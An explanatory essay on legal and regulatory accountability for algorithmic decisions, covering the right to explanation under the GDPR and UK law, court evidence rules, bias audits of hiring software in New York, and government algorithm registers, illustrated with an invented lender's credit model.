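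Jo Hamilton, one of those wrongly convicted, told Computer Weekly in *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. The Government was more cautious in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the injustice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and observes that no change to the presumption can stop people misleading a court. This is true, but it leaves out that the presumption gives prosecutors a reason not to look for a system's faults, whereas having to prove the system reliable would force them to look.

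The Ministry argued more convincingly that requiring proof that every device worked could delay prosecutions, since a great many now include computer records. It suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, including AI outputs, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although these are surely calculated, not just recorded. Its call for evidence closed in April 2025.

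In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. Her amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of the growing use of AI.

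Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that when the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, peers expected the Government to leave the presumption in place and offer a change through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would challenge a system they could not properly access. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has made only a vague promise to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", as reported in Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

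Other countries are also finding reform difficult. A proposed American federal rule would require AI output offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the rule back for revision in June 2026, after critics objected that it might cover routine evidence and favour parties who could afford experts. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a committee in Ontario has proposed that parties to civil cases disclose which AI system produced their evidence, how it was trained and what prompts were used.

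Restoring section 69 would have helped the subpostmasters, but it would suit machine-learning systems less well. Its test is whether the computer was operating properly, and a neural network can run exactly as its engineers intended and still give a wrong answer. If a prosecutor relied on a program that had matched a defendant's face, the jury would learn almost nothing from proof that the program had not malfunctioned. Jurors would need to know how often it wrongly matches people like the defendant, in similar light and with a similar camera, and the defence would need enough access to check the figure.

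## Can a person demand an explanation and challenge the decision?

Louise Amoore objected to learned algorithms in court because a lawyer cannot cross-examine one as he would an eyewitness. In November 2017 she told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that her research team had worked with barristers whose clients' cases depended partly on an algorithm's assessment of risk. The barristers wanted to know broadly how the algorithm had matched their clients to high-risk patterns. Those patterns came from other people's past behaviour, so a client could not explain the match by honestly describing his own.

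Amoore thought it more useful to ask how a decision could have gone otherwise, and whether the correlation behind it was a sound basis for deciding anything, than to show a court every parameter. AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program, has 60 million parameters, and she asked what a court would do with them.

Adrian Weller, on the same panel, said that if an algorithm recommended locking him up for five years, he would want to understand its conclusion "in a way that allows me to disagree with it". He also warned that an organisation forced to explain itself may give a misleading explanation. For example, an online bookseller used to tell customers that it was recommending a book because they had liked another one. Its program actually used a much cleverer method, and Weller thought the bookseller gave that reason to make people buy the book. A lender might similarly be tempted to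 give whichever reason is least likely to provoke a complaint.

### The committee's request and the Government's reply

In its 2018 report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended that the Government publish explanations by default of how algorithms work when they affect people's rights and liberties. It wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to examine how to make these explanations good enough for a reasonable person to challenge the decision. The committee called the "right to explanation" a key part of accountability and noted that people could not formally challenge every algorithmic decision.

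The committee asked the Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, to consider the matter in a review due by May 2019, rather than demanding an immediate change in the law. Its witnesses had disagreed about how much a law could do. The Alan Turing Institute named trade secrets and copyright as two of the biggest hurdles to a right to explanation. The Royal Statistical Society doubted that legislation could set general standards of transparency, because the technology and its uses vary so much.

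The Data Protection Bill then before Parliament gave people a right, at least on paper, to learn the reasoning behind a decision, but only where an intelligence service such as MI5 had processed the data. The right did not cover decisions made by other organisations, such as banks.

The Government replied on 10 September 2018. According to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*, the Government gave the Centre an ongoing role in reviewing whether existing rules were adequate, but did not address the lack of a legal framework for challenging algorithmic decisions. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) calls the reply "overwhelmingly positive". Both accounts can be right, since the Government warmly supported the committee's ideas about sharing data and said little about individual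 rights. UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs' call for algorithm list* quotes the Government as encouraging public servants to be open about their algorithms "where possible" and promising plans in a later National Data Strategy.

Norman Lamb, who chaired the committee, noticed the omission. Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight* reports that he wrote to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to ask for her own answer on the right to explanation.

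### What the GDPR provided

The law under discussion was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect two days after the committee published its report. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people about certain automated decisions when it collects their data or soon after obtaining it from someone else. It must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time, together with a copy of their data.

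Article 22, in its original form, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

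Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. It also adds one more safeguard, a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals are part of a law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, and they cannot create a right by themselves.

Article 22 already let people contest decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions, which cover most lending, so the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was a little too pessimistic about the Bill. The committee observed that the Bill allowed people to ask for a fresh decision only where a law had required or authorised the original one, which would exclude the vast majority of cases. Its complaint about people who never learn that software decided their case was stronger, because they are unlikely to think of contesting the decision.

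### Was there a right to explanation?

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two of the researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, argued in 2017 with Luciano Floridi that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They said it gave people, at most, a right to learn how a system works in general.

Wachter and her co-authors found their best evidence in the text of the law. Article 22 lists three safeguards, and explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had wanted to include it in the article, but the final law mentions it only in the recital. They also pointed out that organisations must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it cannot include the reasons for that decision. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, and they saw no reason to read them differently there.

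Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it can act on it, in particular by using her right to contest the decision. They also denied that explaining a system is sharply distinct from explaining its decisions. Someone who knows how a system works and what information it had about her can often work out why it reached its decision.

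This last argument is strong for the invented lender's weighted sum but fails for its large network. With the weighted sum, the threshold and her file, our applicant could work out why the lender refused her. The same disclosure about the network would give her a score but no reason that she could dispute. If the lender instead told her that the network considers income, missed payments and time at an address, that would be true of every applicant. The disagreement therefore matters most for the most opaque systems, where knowing the general logic does not reveal the reason for a particular decision.

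Wachter and her co-authors had the stronger argument if we consider only the wording of Article 22. But Selbst and Powles better explained the purpose of the rights, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who has no idea what it was based on.

### Two credit scores before the EU court

The EU Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries that OQ believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that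 its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU judges said SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected has not objected.

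In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and in 2019 an Austrian court found that it had not done so adequately. CK then had to go to court again to enforce that finding, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what sort of explanation the agency owed her.

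In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to explain, briefly and in terms CK could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but telling her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result might. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to the authority or the court, which would weigh its interests against hers. A national law could not decide that question in advance by ruling out access.

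The court largely adopted Selbst and Powles's reading, although the kind of explanation it suggested closely resembles the one Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed. Under the judgment, a lender also cannot claim that its network is too complicated to explain, because it can rerun the network with a different income to see whether the result changes, without understanding the weights.

Our applicant could receive an explanation that meets this standard and still not know about the clerk's false entry, so she would also need a copy of her data. OQ sensibly asked SCHUFA for both.

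British courts may consider these judgments but don't have to follow them, because the court gave both after the UK had left the EU.

### Britain replaces Article 22

For years, most critics of Article 22 had complained that it covered too little. University College London told MPs that the article's protections would not apply when a person merely relied on the software's output, and wanted the right to explanation to cover partly automated decisions too. In a Lords debate in February 2020, a peer said that evidence to the Lords' AI committee had made clear that Article 22 did not protect people enough (Parallel Parliament, 2020). According to HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021), when the Government consulted on reform in 2021, the ICO urged ministers to consider extending the article to decisions that AI significantly shapes even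 though a human is involved.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now let software alone make a significant decision without meeting one of the three old exceptions, if it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

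The old approach still applies to special category data, which include information about a person's health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. An organisation that bases a decision even partly on such data needs the person's explicit consent. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or permitted by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. Police forces follow separate but similar rules.

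A decision is covered if it has a legal or similarly significant effect and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision is based on profiling (using software to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

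The European regulators' guidance on the GDPR, as University College London summarised it for MPs, called for reviewers who regularly change decisions and have the authority to do so without being penalised. Our loan officer from the lender's review would probably pass that test because she overrules the software in 39 cases out of 1,000, though she hardly reduces its errors. If her involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant loses the specific right under the new articles to challenge the decision, so a lender can reduce its applicants' rights by adding a reviewer like her.

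Where the articles do apply, the organisation must have measures to inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The requirement to inform her is an improvement, since the old Article 22 did not expressly require organisations to tell people about each decision. None of these measures is called a right to explanation, but other parts of the UK GDPR still require organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, suggests that having to give clear explanations may stop organisations from making much use of their new freedom.

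The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The draft has new material on how to tell whether a decision falls within Article 22A. The ICO said it would keep the earlier guidance available until it had finalised the new version. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026).

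### The arguments for and against the change

The Government wanted a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. It argued that the old exceptions were so narrow and uncertain that they discouraged organisations from using automation that would save time and money, even where nobody would be harmed. People who disliked a decision could still have a human look at it, and the most sensitive data would keep stronger protection. Wiggin adds that the length of the ICO's draft is a sign of how many requirements remain.

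The change is smaller for lenders than it sounds, because they could often rely on the contract exception before, and had to offer human intervention when they did. It matters more for organisations that had no contract with the person, no specific legal authority and no consent. These organisations previously had to keep a human in the decision, but no longer have to.

In a joint letter published by Open Rights Group (2024) before the Act passed, campaigners and others opposed the proposal, arguing that public trust depends on accountability, that models can be wrong, and that AI suppliers are often unwilling or unable to correct their faults. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* objected to the timing, because the Government was weakening protection against automated decisions while pressing public bodies to adopt AI on a large scale.

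The critics' strongest point is that a right of challenge leaves the person affected to notice the decision, suspect that it is wrong and find time to argue, whereas a prohibition made the organisation justify automating the decision before anyone was harmed. A confident applicant who has bank statements to hand may manage a challenge easily. Someone who needs an emergency loan within days will probably try another lender instead, and the first lender will never find out that it made a mistake.

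The safeguards also depend on organisations recognising that they apply. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions but did not realise this, or that safeguards should be in place. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the country, but an employer who thinks a manager is deciding has no reason to tell candidates that a program rejected them.

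### The EU's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates an explicit right to an explanation, which the GDPR mentions only in its preamble. The right applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

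The right applies even when a human took part in the decision. A French lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign every refusal, whereas a British lender might avoid the new Article 22C that way. This addresses the complaint about rubber-stamping that MPs heard in 2018.

The right is also narrower in that it covers only listed uses, excluding critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't include a right to have the decision reconsidered, so a French applicant who wanted that would still need the GDPR or national law. The lender must explain the decision, but if it bought the system from a supplier, it may know little more about it than the supplier has told it.

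Nobody can yet say how well Article 86 works. The main duties for listed high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not cover it. But a right that depends on a system being high-risk is hard to use while the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are not in force. A refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and until then the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment give her more to rely on.

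### One refused applicant in Britain

Suppose our applicant applied online in the summer of 2026, and the lender refused her on the basis of its weighted sum, with no human involvement. The clerk's false entry is still on her file.

The refusal letter should tell her that the decision was automated and how to challenge it. The Act does not specify how much detail the letter must contain, so the only reason given might be that her score was too low. She then asks for a copy of her data and for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The lender normally has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. If the false entry had come from a credit reference agency, she would have to ask that agency to correct its records too, or the next lender would make the same mistake.

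The copy lists as missed a payment that she knows she made. She sends the lender her bank statements and asks it to correct her file and have a person reconsider the refusal. The reviewer now has a document that contradicts the file, which our loan officer usually lacked. With the record corrected, her score is +0.6 and the lender will presumably approve her. It could still refuse, because these rights only entitle her to a proper reconsideration.

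If the lender refuses to correct the entry, she can complain to it formally. Since June 2026, organisations have had to provide a way to make data protection complaints and acknowledge them within 30 days. She can then go to the ICO, or to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms free of charge. She can also ask a court to order the lender to comply with data protection law, and claim compensation if its breach has harmed her, though few people would do that over one false entry if the ombudsman could deal with it.

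A second applicant also earns £30,000, has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on her record, but she really did miss it. She too scores −0.3, and the lender refuses her. However, the lender's payment system had lost payments from many past borrowers and recorded those borrowers as defaulters, so training made the weight for a missed payment too large. With accurate records, the weight would have been 0.5 instead of 0.9, and she would have scored 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.0 = +0.1, enough for approval.

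| Step | First applicant: false entry on her own file | Second applicant: false records about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns that software refused her | She learns the same |
| Copy of data and logic | **She finds the error** | Every entry is true, and the explanation is accurate |
| Representations | She sends proof that she paid | She has nothing to correct |
| Human review | The score rises to +0.6 | A rerun gives −0.3 again |
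| Complaint | A regulator or ombudsman can check the entry against her bank statements | Her complaint gives nobody a reason to examine the training data |
| Court | A judge can order a correction | Disclosure could reveal the fault, if her lawyers knew to look for it |

Data protection law gives the second applicant a copy of her own data, but the evidence she needs is in other people's data. She could use every right available to her and still believe that the lender had treated her correctly. A reviewer might take pity on her and approve the loan, but the weight would stay at 0.9 for the next applicant.

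The ICO could find out more than she can. The 2025 Act allows it to compel witnesses to attend interviews and to request technical reports, so it could require the lender to have someone examine how the model was trained. It would probably first need a reason to suspect the model. One accurate refusal wouldn't provide that reason, but several hundred complaints about the same lender might.

Amoore's barristers would get less from these rules than either applicant would. A judge or jury decides whether their client is guilty, so the verdict isn't an automated decision, however much an algorithm contributed to the evidence. The barristers have to rely on the rules of criminal evidence and disclosure instead.

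### Do people use these rights?

There seem to be no published figures on how many people in the UK ask for human review of an automated decision, or how often the review changes the result. The Government and its critics have therefore argued over the right to challenge decisions without knowing whether people use it. Organisations could easily collect these figures, since they must already have a procedure for handling such requests.

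Determined claimants have won individual cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. It treated the dismissals as automated and ordered Uber to tell the drivers more about how it had made the decisions. But the drivers had lost in the lower court, and they had support from a trade union and a campaign group, a kind of help that few refused borrowers have.

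There is better evidence on what people find when they check their own records. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and about a fifth obtained at least one correction after disputing the report. For about one person in 20, the score then rose enough to put them in a lower-risk band, which could mean a cheaper loan. Without the researcher, many of these people might never have looked. The study covered only errors in people's files, not the quality of the formula that turned those files into scores.

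## Can audits, registers and ethics boards catch errors that nobody can explain?

The second refused applicant cannot discover that the lender trained its rule on false records, because her file is accurate. To find the error, somebody has to compare what happened to many borrowers. In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee considered codes of conduct, audits, certificates, ethics boards, impact assessments and a public list of the Government's algorithms. It called such initiatives "urgently needed" and wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on which should come first.

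Of audits, registers and ethics boards, only an audit of results is likely to find a fault in a learned rule. The others mostly affect whether anyone carries out that audit and acts on its findings.

### How an audit finds a pattern

Suppose that 10,000 of the people who apply to the invented lender in a year would repay. It wrongly refuses 500 of them, and an auditor divides the results between two groups:

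| | Would repay | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Although the overall rate is only 5 per cent, a creditworthy member of group B is 3.5 times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The auditor found this without looking at the model's weights, but she has not explained any of the refusals. At group A's rate the lender would have wrongly refused 40 people in group B instead of 140, so about 100 of the refusals are excess, and she cannot tell from the table which ones. The cause might be a proxy, bad labels or too little data about group B, and each would need a different repair.

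An auditor can rarely check everybody. If she picks 100 creditworthy members of group B at random and finds that the lender wrongly refused 14, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true rate is

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100)

or roughly 7 to 21 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is above group A's 4 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that there is a gap, though not how wide it is. Halving the interval would take a sample of 400. For a group with only 20 creditworthy applicants, she could learn very little.

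All this assumes that the auditor knows who would have repaid, but the lender learns that only about people it lends to. Suppose it refused 2,000 people, including the 500 who would have repaid. Its records do not distinguish those 500 from the 1,500 who would have defaulted. To find out, it could lend to 100 of them at random. About 25 would repay and 75 would default. If it gained £1,000 on each repaid loan and lost £1,000 on each default, the experiment would cost about £50,000. A cheaper method is to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although people who found another lender may not be typical.

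The lender's existing records could still help the second applicant. Training set the weight for a missed payment at 0.9 when it should have been 0.5. Borrowers on £30,000 with one missed payment and eight years at their address score +0.1, so the lender approves them and expects about 52 per cent to repay. With the right weight they would score +0.5, which means 62 per cent. If the lender has repaired its payment system and lends to 1,000 such people, it will expect about 525 to repay and see about 622 do so. That gap is a clear sign, drawn entirely from people the lender approved, that it is too hard on missed payments.

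Auditors can also feed a system fictitious applicants and vary the facts to see what changes, as the Centre for Intelligent Sensing told the Science and Technology Committee. If two files differ only in the applicant's sex and only the man gets a loan, the auditor can tell that the system relies on sex without knowing whether either applicant would have repaid. But this test detects reliance only on facts that the auditor thinks of changing. It would also miss the second applicant's problem, because a lender may reasonably count missed payments against people, and the fault was in how much they counted.

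Audits also go out of date if the system keeps learning. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications told the committee that the owners of such a system would need to update its data and fully revalidate it.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool to make employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

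The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law only requires employers to report the ratio, whatever it is.

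The ratio compares how often a tool selects people, not how often it is wrong about them. Our lender approved 96 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 86 per cent in group B, so its ratio is 0.90. It would pass the four-fifths rule while wrongly refusing group B 3.5 times as often as group A. A program that chose job candidates at random would have an even higher ratio, close to 1, despite being useless for hiring.

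For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight would need an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer posts nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or the law does not apply.

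An employer may also have a financial reason to stay silent. *Null Compliance* puts the highest theoretical fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might give claimants evidence.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of the companies on the list use software to track applicants. Some of that software would fall outside the law, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

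At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The earlier study had found nearly all ratios above 0.8, and both findings can be right because each audit contains many ratios. The figures were also incomplete, because in 83 per cent of audits the auditors had to leave out applicants whose race or sex they did not know.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

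*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 / 120, or 50 per cent. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1. When the researchers made the same calculation for the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known applicants, the share fell to 28 per cent.

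Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and some used randomly generated scores. It also lets employers pool their data, so a firm can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and other firms appeared to repeat results from the same analyses. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

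The city also checked the audits poorly. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

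Albiston and colleagues report that many organisations practise what participants in an American workshop called "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's actions do not necessarily match its public claims or audit reports.

Illinois and California rely less on published ratios. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it for decisions such as hiring. It does not require an audit, but an employer that never tests its software cannot know whether it is breaking the law. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant when somebody sues it for discrimination. Since January 2026, the state's privacy rules have also required many businesses to assess the risks before they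 start using automated technology for significant decisions. These rules give employers a reason to want an honest audit, since a flattering one will not protect them if their software discriminates. However, the rules work only if rejected candidates suspect discrimination and complain, whereas New York's law was supposed to make the results public without a complaint.

### An audit that found something

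The Department for Work and Pensions has audited itself in a more useful way. It uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances (loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment) so that staff can check them for fraud. In February 2024 its analysts reportedly found that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

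The department could measure these errors because staff investigate the people the model flags and find out whether the suspicion was justified. It can count its false accusations but not the frauds it never investigated, which is the reverse of a lender's position.

The public learned of the findings only in December 2024, after Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department had reportedly not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It also withheld details of the groups affected, and defended the model partly by saying that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That official can clear an innocent claimant, but the claimant may still have waited longer for money she needed, and people like her will still attract more suspicion than others. The audit did find a pattern that no single claimant could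 have noticed, but the department was auditing itself and decided alone what to do about the result.

### Codes, certificates and impact assessments

Codes of conduct cannot detect errors by themselves, but a precise code can require somebody to look for them. If a lender promised to publish its rate of wrong refusals for each group every year, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise. Most of the codes described to the Science and Technology Committee were much vaguer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had agreed, for instance, to strive "to understand and respect the interests of all parties", and it is hard to see how an auditor could show that they had not tried.

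In evidence published by UK Parliament, Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, told the committee that an industry such as financial services could write its own code, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and her office would review and endorse. Third parties could then certify that firms were using AI fairly. The Alan Turing Institute similarly suggested seals for algorithms that had produced fair and non-discriminatory outcomes.

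A certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and it applies to the version tested. Customers can use it without understanding the test, provided they can trust the certifier. The ICO has since approved a few certification schemes under data protection law, for things such as age checks and the disposal of old computers, but none would show our applicant whether her lender's model was fair.

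An impact assessment is an organisation's own written forecast of the risks to people and its plan for reducing them. The GDPR already required one for high-risk uses of personal data, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called these assessments "an essential safeguard". The committee wanted the ICO and the Centre to encourage publication and to consider whether regulators had enough legal power to compel better assessments. British organisations still have no general duty to publish them.

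Assessments are most useful before a system exists, when the plan is easy to change. They can catch only the risks that the people who write them think of, and those people usually want the project to go ahead. The Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's assessment for its facial recognition cameras inadequate. Two years after the committee reported, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) still described audits and impact assessments as "proposed tools".

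### West Midlands Police and its ethics committee

Ethics boards can ask whether anyone should build a system at all, a question that accuracy tests cannot answer. The ICO told the Science and Technology Committee that the boards could also make a system's development more open by publishing their discussions. TechUK, which represents technology companies, worried that the boards would burden small firms.

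In 2019 West Midlands Police and the local police and crime commissioner set up one of the best-known British ethics boards. Its members, who include people from outside the force, advise on the force's data projects and publish minutes of their meetings, but the chief constable makes the final decision.

In 2020 the committee considered a model being developed to forecast who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy reportedly fell below 20 per cent. The committee refused to support further work on the model in that form.

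This was a good decision, and a force without such a committee might have found it easier to carry on quietly. But the developers, not the committee, found the error. If they hadn't checked their data, the committee would have discussed the model's ethics believing that it was right three times in four. An ethics board therefore needs either its own analysts or the power to commission an independent audit, and most boards have neither.

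### A list of the Government's algorithms

People can only ask for an audit of a system they know exists. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted the Government to publish and maintain a list of the algorithms with significant impacts in central government, and to appoint a minister to oversee them. UKAuthority reported that the Government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal for a list, and Civil Service World noted that it did not respond to the request for a minister.

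The committee also thought that somebody might have spotted the breast-screening error much sooner if the software's code had been more widely available. It recognised that this would be harder with machine learning. University College London warned that publishing a trained model might expose personal data from the training set, and Nick Jennings added that people who know how a system works can learn to deceive it. For example, after Google published its original method for ranking web pages, spammers paid one another for links to raise their rankings.

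New York City's council had earlier considered a bolder measure, requiring city agencies to publish the code of all their algorithms, but settled for a task force. The city now has an annual register of agencies' tools. Its weakness is that agencies report their own tools, as a state audit pointed out in August 2026, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest register contained a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but the share of agencies' tools it covers is unknown.

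Britain's register has the same weakness. The Government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Each record describes what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Publication was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers announced that it would become compulsory for government departments, though by policy rather than by law.

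In March 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the register had contained only 33 records in January. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 32 were already using AI. Public Law Project, a charity with no special access, had reportedly listed more than 50 automated tools in government by the end of 2024, relying largely on freedom of information requests. These counts use different definitions, so the differences between them are not the number of missing records, but the Government's register should not be shorter than a charity's list.

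More records have appeared since. Even a complete register would not list wrong decisions, and a department could accurately describe a biased model without knowing it was biased. But a journalist, a claimant's lawyer or an MP could use the register to see that the model exists and ask for its error rates.

### What happened to the Centre

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a role in most of these recommendations. The Government intended to set up the Centre by law, and the committee wanted it to report to Parliament every year. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry* records that Norman Lamb wrote to the Culture Secretary, Jeremy Wright, about the Centre in July 2018.

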